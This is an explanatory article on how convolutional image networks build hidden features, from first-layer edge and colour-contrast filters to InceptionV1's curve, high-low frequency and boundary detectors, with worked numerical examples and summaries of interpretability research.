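# Hidden features in image networks, and whether people can read them as edges, colours or other patterns

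## How a network combines pixels into features

An image network is a program that turns the pixel values of a picture into a result, usually a set of scores for what the picture shows, such as a husky, a fire engine or a teapot. It works in stages called layers. The first layer computes several numbers for each spot in the picture from the pixels around it, the second layer computes new numbers from those, and so on until the last layer produces the scores. The numbers in between are called hidden because they are neither the input nor the output. Anyone with a copy of the network can print them out, but it is hard to say what they stand for.

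Some features are easy to name. One number in the network may be high wherever the picture has a vertical edge, and another wherever blue meets yellow. Many other features fit no obvious description, and researchers disagree about how much of a network people can hope to read this way.

A *unit* is one hidden neuron or, in the convolutional networks that most of this research concerns, one channel, which repeats the same small calculation at every position in the image. A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image or position. A *feature* is any function of the image that the network computes internally, whether one unit represents it or several do so jointly.

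### Filter, bias and ReLU

A greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values, for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. A *filter* is a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along by one position and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture. This operation, called a *convolution*, produces a new grid with one number per position.

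*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives about the smallest useful example of a filter. The picture is six pixels high and eight wide, white with a black band down the middle, and the filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1. From left to right, the output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the picture is turned on its side, the output is 0 throughout, because the filter compares only horizontal neighbours.

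Two steps follow the sum. The unit adds a fixed number, its bias, and then applies a ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. In symbols:

activation = max(0, w·x + b)

Here w·x is the sum of each pixel value multiplied by its weight, and b is the bias. A negative bias works as a threshold. With b = −1, a faint edge that sums to 0.9 produces no activation, while a strong edge that sums to 3 produces an activation of 2.

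A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so a 3×3 filter on it has 27 weights. If those weights favour blue on one side of the patch and yellow on the other, the unit is a *colour-contrast detector*, which responds where one colour meets a roughly opposite one.

The weights start out random, and a training procedure changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. In the textbook chapter's example, the two-weight filter starts with a random pair of weights and, given only the picture and the desired output, reaches 1.04 and −0.93 after ten rounds of correction. The desired output was an edge map, so training was bound to produce an edge filter. Networks that learn only to name objects also end up with edge and colour filters in their first layer, which needs a separate explanation.

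### An edge detector in numbers

Suppose a 3×3 filter has columns of −1, 0 and +1, and a bias of 0. On a patch whose right-hand column is white (1) and whose other pixels are black (0), each of the three white pixels is multiplied by +1, so the sum is 3. On the mirrored patch, with the white column on the left, the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. This unit is an *edge detector*, a unit that responds to a light-dark boundary at some orientation, but this one responds only when the light side is on the right.

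A second unit with the negated filter, +1, 0, −1, does the reverse. A unit in the second layer can then add the two activations, each with a weight of 1.

| Patch | First unit, after ReLU | Negated unit, after ReLU | Second-layer sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right column white | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Left column white | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All white | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top row white | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second-layer unit detects a vertical edge whichever side is light, and it ignores plain brightness and horizontal edges. Without the ReLU, the two first-layer numbers would be 3 and −3 on every such edge and would cancel. The ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, so the sum keeps the size of the contrast but loses its sign. More generally, a stack of layers that only multiply and add is equivalent to a single such layer.

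Real networks contain this arrangement. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Many of the network's first-layer filters resemble Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade outwards. These filters almost always come in pairs, with one the negative of the other. Some second-layer units have positive weights from both filters in a pair, and these units respond to an edge almost regardless of its exact position or which side is dark. The second layer's filters are one position wide, so each second-layer unit has exactly one weight for each first-layer unit, as in the worked example.

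### Wider regions and the layered picture

In most layers the filters are wider than one position, and then each new layer draws on a larger part of the image. The *receptive field* of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation at one position. For a first-layer unit with a 3×3 filter it is a 3×3 patch. A second-layer unit with a 3×3 filter takes in nine neighbouring first-layer positions, whose patches overlap, and together they cover 5×5 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

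r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

The sum runs over the layers l, kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of positions a layer moves its filter at each step. If the first layer in the example moved its filter two pixels at a time, the second-layer unit would cover 7×7 pixels instead of 5×5. These sizes are upper limits on the area that can affect a unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre of this area in a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the area has a noticeable effect in practice.

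Because each layer combines features from the one before it over a wider region of the image, later layers seem likely to detect more complex features. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post about GoogLeNet, describes the network as detecting edges first, then building textures from edges, patterns from textures, and parts of objects from patterns.

From 1959 on, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. As *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* recounts, they found simple cells, which respond to an edge or grating at a particular orientation and position, and complex cells, which also respond to a particular orientation but tolerate shifts in where the light and dark bands fall. They proposed that the visual system builds more complex responses by pooling simpler ones. Fukushima (1980),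 in *Neocognitron*, turned this idea into a layered network that learned without labels. In his computer simulation, each cell in the last layer came to respond to only one pattern, wherever it appeared in the picture.

### When no word fits

The combinations need not be ones people have names for. For example, a second-layer unit might have a weight of 0.7 on a vertical-edge detector, 0.5 on a diagonal-edge detector at a neighbouring position and −0.4 on a colour-contrast detector. If their activations are 3, 2 and 1, the unit's activation is 2.1 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.7.

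The unit outputs 1.4 for a vertical edge of strength 2 with nothing else present, and also for a diagonal edge of strength 2.8 with no vertical edge. A vertical edge of strength 1 gives 0.7, but adding a colour contrast of strength 2 lowers the sum to −0.1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The steps are the same as for the two-sided edge detector, and the formula describes the unit completely and exactly. However, there is no word for what the unit detects, and a phrase such as "edges, mostly vertical, without much colour" is wrong about some of its responses.

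In the fifth layer of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found many units that had no simple description in terms of lines and colours and were not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to much else. Other units detect patterns that have no everyday name but are easy to grasp once explained. For example, *high-low frequency detectors* respond where fine detail on one side of a patch gives way to smoother texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of these units.

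### Two ways of looking at a feature

The exact formula for a unit several layers deep involves thousands of weights, too many for a person to interpret directly. Researchers mostly look at images instead. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes the two usual ways of doing this.

The simpler method is to run a collection of images through the network and keep the *strongest-activating images*, those that give the feature its highest activations. This requires no mathematics and shows real inputs. But Erhan and colleagues pointed out that somebody must still decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and that often only part of each image is responsible for the activation. *Learned Features*, a chapter on these methods, gives the example of top images that all show a dog with a tennis ball. We cannot tell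 from them whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or the two together.

The alternative is to make an image from scratch, which researchers now call *feature visualisation* and Erhan and colleagues called activation maximisation. They posed it as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The method searches all images x of a fixed overall size ρ for the one that gives the highest activation h. Without the size limit, the search would never end, because doubling every pixel value doubles the sum in a simple filter. The search starts from random noise. At each step it works out whether raising or lowering each pixel slightly would increase the activation, adjusts all the pixels accordingly and rescales the image. It repeats this until the activation stops rising. For a first-layer unit, the resulting image is the filter itself, up to scale. For the edge filter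 above, it runs from dark on the left through grey to light on the right.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural photographs 12 pixels wide. They started each search from nine different noise images, and most starts led to roughly the same picture. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. The agreement disappeared with patches 20 pixels wide, and they suspected that the method had worked so well only because the first images were so simple.

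On large networks the plain version fails in a different way. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported in *Feature Visualization* that it produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise to which the unit responds strongly. They did not fully understand why, but they traced part of the effect to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the pixel-by-pixel corrections. Researchers counter the noise with regularisation, meaning any extra constraint that pushes the search towards images with a more natural structure. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, though both also discourage genuine edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Or they can confine the search to images that a second network,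 trained on photographs, can generate. This gives the most lifelike results but also the most doubtful ones, because it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the unit under study and how much from the second network. Every feature visualisation therefore depends partly on a choice its maker made, which is one reason critics think such pictures can mislead.

The two methods work best as checks on each other. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image for one InceptionV1 unit, and it showed a pair of eyes and some downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several images at once, with a term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and one of them showed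 a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

### What "interpretable" can mean

A *reading* is a claim in human terms about what a feature responds to, such as "this unit responds to dog fur". Researchers use "interpretable" in at least three senses, so whether a reading makes a unit interpretable depends on which sense is meant.

Sometimes, reading a feature means matching it to a named concept. Researchers test the match using pictures in which people have outlined every dog, stripe and patch of sky, and measure how well the outlines overlap with the regions where the unit is most active. *Learned Features* describes the standard procedure, Network Dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017. The score is objective once the labels exist, but the procedure can only find concepts that are on the list. A high-low frequency detector would fail the test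 if nobody had labelled boundaries between high-frequency and low-frequency regions.

Others mean that people can predict the feature's responses. They test this by letting someone study a unit and then asking which of two new pictures will activate it more. A person can pick up the pattern without being able to name it. A name may also not be enough, since someone who knew only the label "dog fur" would not have guessed the spoon. In the toy case above, anyone who knows the three weights and the three incoming activations can predict the unnamed unit's response perfectly.

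In the most demanding sense, people can read a feature if their reading predicts what happens when someone changes it. If a unit stands for dog fur and the network uses it that way, then setting its activation to 0 should lower the score for "husky" and barely change the score for "fire engine". A unit can fail this test even if it closely matches its concept and people can predict its activation well. For example, a unit may respond reliably to fur, but if all its outgoing weights are close to 0, removing it changes almost nothing.

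Researchers hold four main views on how far people can read the deeper features. Some think people can read a network layer by layer, because understandable features combine through understandable weights into others. Others find single units too muddled to read and look instead for readable features in *directions*, which are weighted combinations of the units in one layer. A third group argues that networks rely heavily on patterns that help tell one kind of object from another but that people do not recognise, so much of what a network computes has no good human interpretation. Sceptics of the methods argue that hand-picked units, top-ranked photographs and optimised images make features look more readable than they are.

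## Edges and colour contrasts in the first layer

The four views differ on deep features but not on what the first layer does. A first-layer filter has one grid of weights for each colour channel, so anyone can rescale the weights to the range of a screen, with mid-grey for a weight of 0, and view them as a tiny colour image. Deeper filters cannot be displayed this way because their weights multiply the activations of other units, often hundreds of them, and a screen has only three colour channels.

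### What the filters look like

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide. Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues printed all 96 in their paper. Some are striped patches, with many angles and stripe widths, and others are coloured blobs. The network ran on two graphics processors that exchanged data only at certain layers. In every training run, whatever the random starting weights, the filters on one processor became largely colourless and those on the other largely coloured.

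"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" reports that Gabor filters and colour contrasts make up most of the first layer in every vision model the researchers had examined. InceptionV1's own filters are recognisable, but the paper calls them "messy". It suggests that training corrections may have reached the first layer only weakly, because the network predates batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations that makes deep networks easier to train. A later version with batch normalisation has crisper filters, which is consistent with this explanation.

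The training task seems to have little effect on what the first layer learns. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes oriented edge and blob detectors as the usual result whatever task a convolutional network is trained on, and *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes Gabor-like filters "in a wide range of settings".

The evidence for vision transformers is thinner. These networks cut the picture into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and multiply each patch by a set of filters of the same size. A common large version has 1,024 filters, each of which produces one number per patch. Researchers usually display the filters' leading principal components, the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) shows 16 components for transformers trained on ImageNet in two ways.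 Training without labels, by a method called DINOv2, appeared to produce more fine-grained patterns, while training on labels, by a method called DeiT III, gave clearer ones. However, a component may look like a clean grating even if no single filter does, so these pictures cannot establish how many individual filters detect edges.

The name "edge detector" is also not quite accurate for a first-layer unit. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) takes an edge to be a place where intensity changes rapidly, and argues that a detector should therefore ignore the absolute brightness, the colour channel and the direction of the change. A single first-layer unit does not fully meet this standard, because it responds to only one direction of change, and also to uniform brightness if its weights do not add up to 0.

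### Sparse coding

Part of the explanation for these filters is older than AlexNet and involves no object names at all. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns from which a program could rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph while using only a few patterns at a time. They minimised this quantity:

E = Σₓ [ I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

I(x) is the brightness of the patch at pixel x. Each φᵢ is one of the patterns, and aᵢ is the amount of it in the patch, so the inner sum is the rebuilt patch and the squared bracket is the error at one pixel. The last sum is the penalty for using many patterns at once. S is a function such as the absolute value, σ sets the scale of the amounts, and λ sets how much weight sparseness gets relative to accuracy. The program finds the best amounts for each patch with the patterns held fixed, then adjusts the patterns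 slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps.

The choice of S matters a great deal. Suppose one set of patterns rebuilds a patch with the amounts 1, 0, 0, 0 and another set rebuilds it equally well with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squares would not distinguish them. The absolute values add up to 1 and 2, so a penalty on absolute values favours the first set, which needs only one pattern. Photographs contain many edges, and one edge-shaped pattern can rebuild most of a patch that contains an edge, whereas it takes many smooth waves spanning the whole patch to make one sharp step.

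Olshausen and Field's patterns were localised, oriented and limited to a narrow range of stripe widths, much like the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to look for readable directions in deep layers, descend from this method.) But Olshausen and Field's objective explicitly requires sparseness, and the training of an image classifier usually does not. A full explanation must therefore include the properties of the photographs that lead both procedures to the same filters.

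### Why pairs of pixels are not enough

The simplest statistics relating pixels in a collection of images are covariances, which measure how strongly the brightness of one pixel varies with that of another. Any scene can appear shifted slightly to the left or right, so the covariance of two pixels depends almost entirely on the distance and direction between them. As a result, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of all these values, are approximately sinusoidal waves.

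A ring of four pixels shows why. Each pixel has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the pixel opposite. A learning rule that depends only on pairwise statistics in effect multiplies a filter by the pixels' covariance matrix.

| Filter | After multiplication by the covariance matrix |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (one spot) | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 (one full wave) | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
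| 1, 1, 1, 1 (uniform) | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The spot smears out over its neighbours, while the wave and the uniform filter keep their shape and change only in size, if at all. The same holds for larger images. Principal component analysis, which uses only the covariance to find the directions of greatest variance, returns waves that extend across the whole patch. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) shows such waves for patches of ImageNet photographs, and they look nothing like AlexNet's filters.

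At an edge, many pixels change together along a line, and pairwise averages such as the covariance lose that alignment. The covariance would describe pixel values completely if they followed a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many variables), but pixel values in photographs are far from Gaussian. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested whether this difference makes filters local.

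Ingrosso and Goldt generated artificial images, 28 pixels wide, by drawing smooth Gaussian noise z and passing each pixel through a function that flattens out at both ends, erf(g·z/√2) up to scale. When g is small the image stays blurry and nearly Gaussian, while a large g pushes most pixels close to one of two extremes, with sharp boundaries in between. They trained a network to distinguish images with short-range correlations from images with longer-range ones. Each of its 100 hidden units received all 784 pixels, so nothing in the design forced a filter to be local. They then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance.

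The inverse participation ratio measured how local each filter was. It is the sum of the fourth powers of the weights divided by the square of the sum of their squares, which gives 1 for a filter with a single non-zero weight and about 0.001 for one with 784 equal weights. On the sharp images, the network exceeded 98% accuracy, and about half its units developed filters confined to a small region, while the rest developed wave patterns. On the Gaussian images, accuracy was slightly lower and no unit developed a local filter.

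For a single simplified unit they derived the cause. Leaving out the average over the two classes of image, the weights w change at the rate

A · Cw + B · ΔT(w, w, w)

where C is the covariance matrix, ΔT is the part of the four-pixel statistics that pairs of pixels do not account for, and A and B are numbers. For Gaussian images ΔT is 0, and the weights settle into a few waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt kept only the Gaussian part of the statistics for the sharp images, the filter failed to localise at every value of g. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between pictures of filters, since it removes the proposed cause and the effect disappears.

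However, non-Gaussian pixel values do not always produce local filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, studied one ReLU unit on the same kind of task and varied the excess kurtosis of the pixel values. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve, −2 for pixels that take only two extreme values, and positive when most values lie near the middle with a few far out. When it was sufficiently negative, weights that were already large grew faster than their neighbours and the filter became local. When it was sufficiently positive, the filter became a wave, although those images were just as far from Gaussian. On one data set, the theory also correctly predicted the filter's exact position in the image in 26 of 28 runs.

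Both studies used synthetic images, and neither fully explains AlexNet's stripes. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that their units have no preferred orientation, one of the two properties that define an edge detector. Ingrosso and Goldt note that networks without built-in local filters do not develop them when trained in the ordinary way to classify real images. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) adds pruning, which repeatedly deletes a trained network's smallest weights. Local filters appeared in networks trained on small ImageNet pictures, but not in networks trained on images with only Gaussian statistics. So the dependence on higher-order structure holds for real photographs too, at least under pruning.

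Ricci and colleagues connect the theory to full-sized networks through independent component analysis, a method for finding the filter whose output over many patches is least like a bell curve. On 100,000 ImageNet patches, it returns localised, oriented filters similar to AlexNet's. An edge filter fits the criterion well because its output is near 0 over sky and walls and large at the occasional boundary. Ricci and colleagues also tracked three convolutional networks during training and found that the excess kurtosis of the first-layer filter outputs stayed near 0 at first, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. AlexNet's Gabor shapes emerged during that rise.

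The timing is suggestive, but Lufkin and colleagues give a reason not to rely on it too much. They built data on which a filter's output has infinite kurtosis, and their unit still learned a wave. On another data set, with strongly positive pixel kurtosis, independent component analysis found local filters but their networks did not. Independent component analysis and the networks therefore follow different rules, even though they learn similar filters from photographs.

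### What the gradients predict

A different line of work asks how a network's filters relate to what the trained network is sensitive to. Take one patch of one image and work out how much the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form a vector g, the gradient. Multiplying every entry of g by every other entry gives a square table, the outer product g gᵀ, and averaging such tables over all patches and images gives the *average gradient outer product*. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that it predicts the learned weights, and Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended the claim to filters:

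WᵀW ∝ average of g gᵀ

Each row of W is one filter, so each entry of WᵀW is the product of two pixels' weights, summed over all filters. In a patch of two pixels with the single filter (1, −1), WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. If the network's output depends only on the difference between the two pixels, every gradient with respect to the pixels is a multiple of (1, −1), and the average outer product of these gradients has the same pattern.

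In trained fully connected networks, the two sides of the formula correlated above 0.97 for the first layer. In AlexNet and VGG13, another ImageNet classifier, they correlated above 0.9 in every convolutional layer, and the correlations were weaker before training. Beaglehole and colleagues then used the formula to find features without training a neural network. They fitted a kernel machine, which classifies an image by comparing it with the training images, and computed its average gradient outer product. They used this table to re-weight the pixels in each patch, fitted the machine again and repeated the process. After training on photographs of house numbers 32 pixels wide, the strongest patterns in the table resembled edge detectors. They also picked out edges in much larger ImageNet photographs of different subjects.

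That result is good evidence that edge filters come from the pictures and the task, and do not depend on anything specific to neural networks. Beaglehole and colleagues claim too much when they call the average gradient outer product the mathematical origin of edge detectors. The formula links the filters to the gradients of an already trained predictor, but does not explain why those gradients look like edges. Some agreement between the filters and the gradients is also automatic. The network processes a patch only through its filters, so by the chain rule every gradient with respect to the patch is a weighted sum of those filters.

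WᵀW also gives little information about single units. Replacing two filters f₁ and f₂ with (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 leaves WᵀW unchanged, although the new filters may look quite different from the old ones. The formula predicts which patterns the layer as a whole is sensitive to, but not whether its units are clean edge detectors or mixtures.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative to the gradient formula, with a firmer derivation. At the end of training, the effect of the data on each weight exactly balances the effect of weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks weights towards 0. Rearranging the equation for this balance gives an expression for WᵀW. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs, this expression generally fitted the learned weights better than the gradient formula did.

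### Why colours come in opposite pairs

The red, green and blue values of a pixel rise and fall together, because a brighter light or a paler surface usually raises all three. Suppose, for illustration, that the three channels vary equally, that green has a correlation of 0.95 with each of the others, and that red and blue, which lie furthest apart in the spectrum, have a correlation of 0.85. Three uncorrelated combinations then account for all the variation:

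| Combination | Share of the variation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| red + green + blue, nearly equal weights | 94.5% | brightness |
| red − blue | 5% | orange-red against blue |
| red + blue − about 2 × green | 0.5% | magenta against green |

Once one unit measures brightness, any combination of the colour channels that is uncorrelated with brightness must give some channels positive weights and others negative ones. A unit that computes such a combination responds to one colour and is suppressed by a roughly opposite one. Pairwise statistics don't produce local filters, but they are enough to produce this colour opposition, because the three channels have no counterpart to shifting a picture sideways.

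A network presumably uses many filters for a twentieth of the variation because the labels require it, since a lemon and a lime differ little in brightness or shape. Correlation alone does not explain so many filters. Real networks also need not learn exactly these axes. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) found a preference for green and magenta in trained networks, and some units in an early, deliberately narrow layer responded most to orange-red or to cyan-blue. Those hues match the table, but the paper cautions that a unit's preferred hues do not show which type of opposition it has learned.

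To find out how many units depend on colour, Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell (2018) scored each unit of a network with five convolutional layers. They ran the image patches that activate a unit through the network twice, in colour and in greyscale. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), which applies the index to other networks, gives it as

α = 1 − (sum of activations for the grey patches) / (sum of activations for the colour patches)

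A unit whose activations add up to 40 on colour images and 38 on grey versions scores 0.05 for colour selectivity, and one that drops from 40 to 10 scores 0.75. *Planckian Jitter* treats units below 0.1 as essentially colour-blind and units above 0.25 as highly colour-selective. Rafegas and Vanrell found many colour-selective units in all five layers. In the first layer, the opposing colour pairs were black and white, red and cyan, blue and yellow, and magenta and green.

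The index shows whether a unit needs colour, but a unit that responds to plain blue sky scores as high as one that responds to a border between blue and yellow. Identifying the opposed pairs therefore requires a separate check of which colours are involved. An earlier index in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the colours directly. It averages the image patches that activate a unit into one small picture, then measures the angle between the main direction of colour variation in that picture and the grey axis. If a unit responds to many different colours, its average picture is grey and it gets a low score, so this index picks out units tied to particular colours.

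### Networks without edge filters

Researchers can also test whether a network needs edge and colour filters by preventing it from learning them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, left every spatial filter (any filter wider than one position) at its random starting values and trained only the other weights. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 1.9% in ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide-ResNet-50x2 and MobileNet v2, and by at least 16% in the other networks they tested.

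The networks that performed well follow their spatial filters with filters one position wide, which mix the outputs of the random ones. Mixing outputs is equivalent to mixing the filters themselves, provided no ReLU comes in between. For example, twice the random filter (0.6, 0.2) minus twice the random filter (0.1, 0.7) is (1, −1), the edge filter from the textbook example. With enough random filters, mixing can produce any filter of the same size. The small loss in accuracy therefore means that no single unit in the first layer has to detect an edge, as long as later weights can assemble the equivalent. Edges may still be useful to a classifier.

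*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) uses a network with a fixed set of 16 edge filters, each three pixels wide. The weights in each filter add up to 0, so areas of uniform brightness produce no signal. The network can still learn to classify images, as the title indicates, which suggests that edge filters are a sufficient starting point as well as a common one.

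Ordinary networks tend to learn edge filters in their first layer, but a network's design can also move edge detection to a later one. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) describes a network that Lindsey and colleagues trained on greyscale images. Its second layer had very few units, to imitate the narrow optic nerve. The early layers developed centre-surround filters, which compare a spot with the ring around it, and oriented edge filters appeared only after the bottleneck.

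### Edge-shaped filters in deep layers

In most networks, a deep filter spans many input units at once, so its weights do not form a single picture. But in depthwise-separable networks, each spatial filter works on the activations of just one unit from the layer before, and a separate step mixes the units. Each spatial filter is therefore a single grid that people can look at, at any depth.

Zahra Babaiee and colleagues collected millions of such filters. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that the filters from all layers fell into a few classes that resemble a Gaussian blur or its derivatives, the standard shapes for smoothing and edge detection. Babaiee and colleagues could replace the whole collection with eight "master key filters" without a major loss of performance. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* also substitutes idealised mathematical versions of the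 shapes in ConvNeXt, a depthwise-separable network, with results almost as good as those of the learned filters.

A filter of this kind in a deeper layer compares neighbouring activations, so what it detects depends on what those activations represent, and is not necessarily a light-dark edge. Suppose a unit in the previous layer responds to fur, and its activations along one row are 0, 0, 2, 2. The filter (−1, 1) turns them into 0, 2, 0, which marks where the fur begins. If a black dog is lying on a black sofa, the photograph may have almost no light-dark edge there, but the filter will still respond.

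## The view that features can be read layer by layer

What a deep filter detects depends on what its inputs represent, so one way to study a network is to start with the first layer. If people can name its features, they can try to work out the second layer from the weights between the two, then the third from the second, and so on. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, did this for InceptionV1 in a series of articles called Circuits, which the online journal *Distill* published in 2020 and 2021.

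Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims in *Zoom In*. The first is that features are the basic parts of a network and that people can understand them. The second is that features are connected in *circuits*, sets of features and the weights that compute one from the others, and that people can read those weights as an algorithm. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. A feature is in principle a direction, but most of their examples are single units.

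"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, of which two held up and one was badly wrong. It claims only that the typical unit or direction is understandable, and that the explanation is usually simple once found, though not always easy to find. Neither one unreadable unit nor a handful of well-understood ones would therefore settle whether the paper is right.

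### From edges to object boundaries

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorts the 1,056 units in the network's early layers into families of units that detect similar things. Each share below is a proportion of the units in that layer.

| Layer | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | edge filters and colour contrasts (about 85% together) |
| 2 | 64 | position-tolerant edge detectors, broader colour contrasts |
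| 3 | 192 | lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | 256 | high-low frequency detectors (15 units, 6%), black-and-white detectors, small circles, triangles |
| 5 | 480 | curve detectors (10 units, 2%), object boundaries, fur, crude head detectors |

The 85% comes from Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the overview.

Second-layer units combine edge filters of opposite sign, as in the earlier two-sided edge detector. Third-layer filters are three positions wide, so a unit there can combine different edges in different places. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on a rising edge at the left, a level edge in the middle and a falling edge at the right, with a bias of −3. If an arch gives each of those edge detectors an activation of 2, the unit outputs 6 − 3 = 3. With one end of the arch missing, it outputs 1, and for a single edge it outputs 0. The tiny curve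 detectors in InceptionV1's third layer combine edge pieces in roughly this way. These curve detectors and the line and corner detectors in the same layer also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their patterns.

Some units in the fourth layer compare colour with its absence, not with an opposite colour as the earlier colour-contrast units do. Almost all the large weights of a black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour features. With three colour inputs, a simplified version would be

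activation = max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

The unit outputs 1 for a grey patch and 0 if any colour feature has an activation of 1 or more. In logical terms, it computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or colour 3)". Such a unit may help the classifier because some ImageNet categories probably contain more greyscale photographs than others.

### Features nobody expected

High-low frequency detectors, which respond to a change from fine to smooth texture, confused the Circuits researchers at first. They are the main counterexample to the idea that researchers find only the patterns they already have in mind. A critic could suspect this because a person might have guessed edges, lines and curves in advance.

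The photographs that most strongly activate one of these units include a hummingbird's head feathers and a microphone's latticework, both against a blurred background. But they also include watermark text, where there is no object boundary. To test this interpretation, the researchers drew patterns with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, then varied the angle of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

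The weights show how the network builds these units. Let W(p, i) be the weight from third-layer unit i at position p in the filter. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the researchers approximated these weights with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation:

W(p, i) ≈ s_H(p) · h(i) + s_L(p) · l(i)

Here h and l are two groups of third-layer units, each with non-negative weights, and s_H and s_L describe where in the patch each group excites or inhibits the detector. One group responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, largely regardless of angle. The spatial patterns s_H and s_L were nearly mirror images.

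For example, suppose there are two positions, left and right, with spatial patterns s_H = (1, −1) for fine texture and s_L = (−1, 1) for smooth texture. Fine texture of strength 3 on the left and smooth texture of strength 2 on the right give 3 + 2 = 5. Swapping the two textures gives −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Fine texture of strength 3 on both sides gives 3 − 3 = 0. Rotating the spatial patterns gives a detector for another angle, and the real weights rotate in this way from one unit to the next.

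InceptionV1 passes its third-layer activations through a small number of intermediate units before this step, and this bottleneck alone might have produced such a tidy factorisation. However, the researchers found similar pairs of groups in networks without the bottleneck.

Fifth-layer boundary detectors combine input from high-low frequency detectors with ordinary edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. One that detects vertical boundaries has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors for both directions of change, so it responds whichever side is in focus. Of the 20 fifth-layer units with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. Some units have negative weights from these detectors, which makes them respond less where an object appears to end and more where it continues.

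The name of a family of units may not describe how the network uses them. For example, "triangle detector" is a fair description of what activates some units in the fourth layer, but later layers often seem to use these units to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to find convex outlines.

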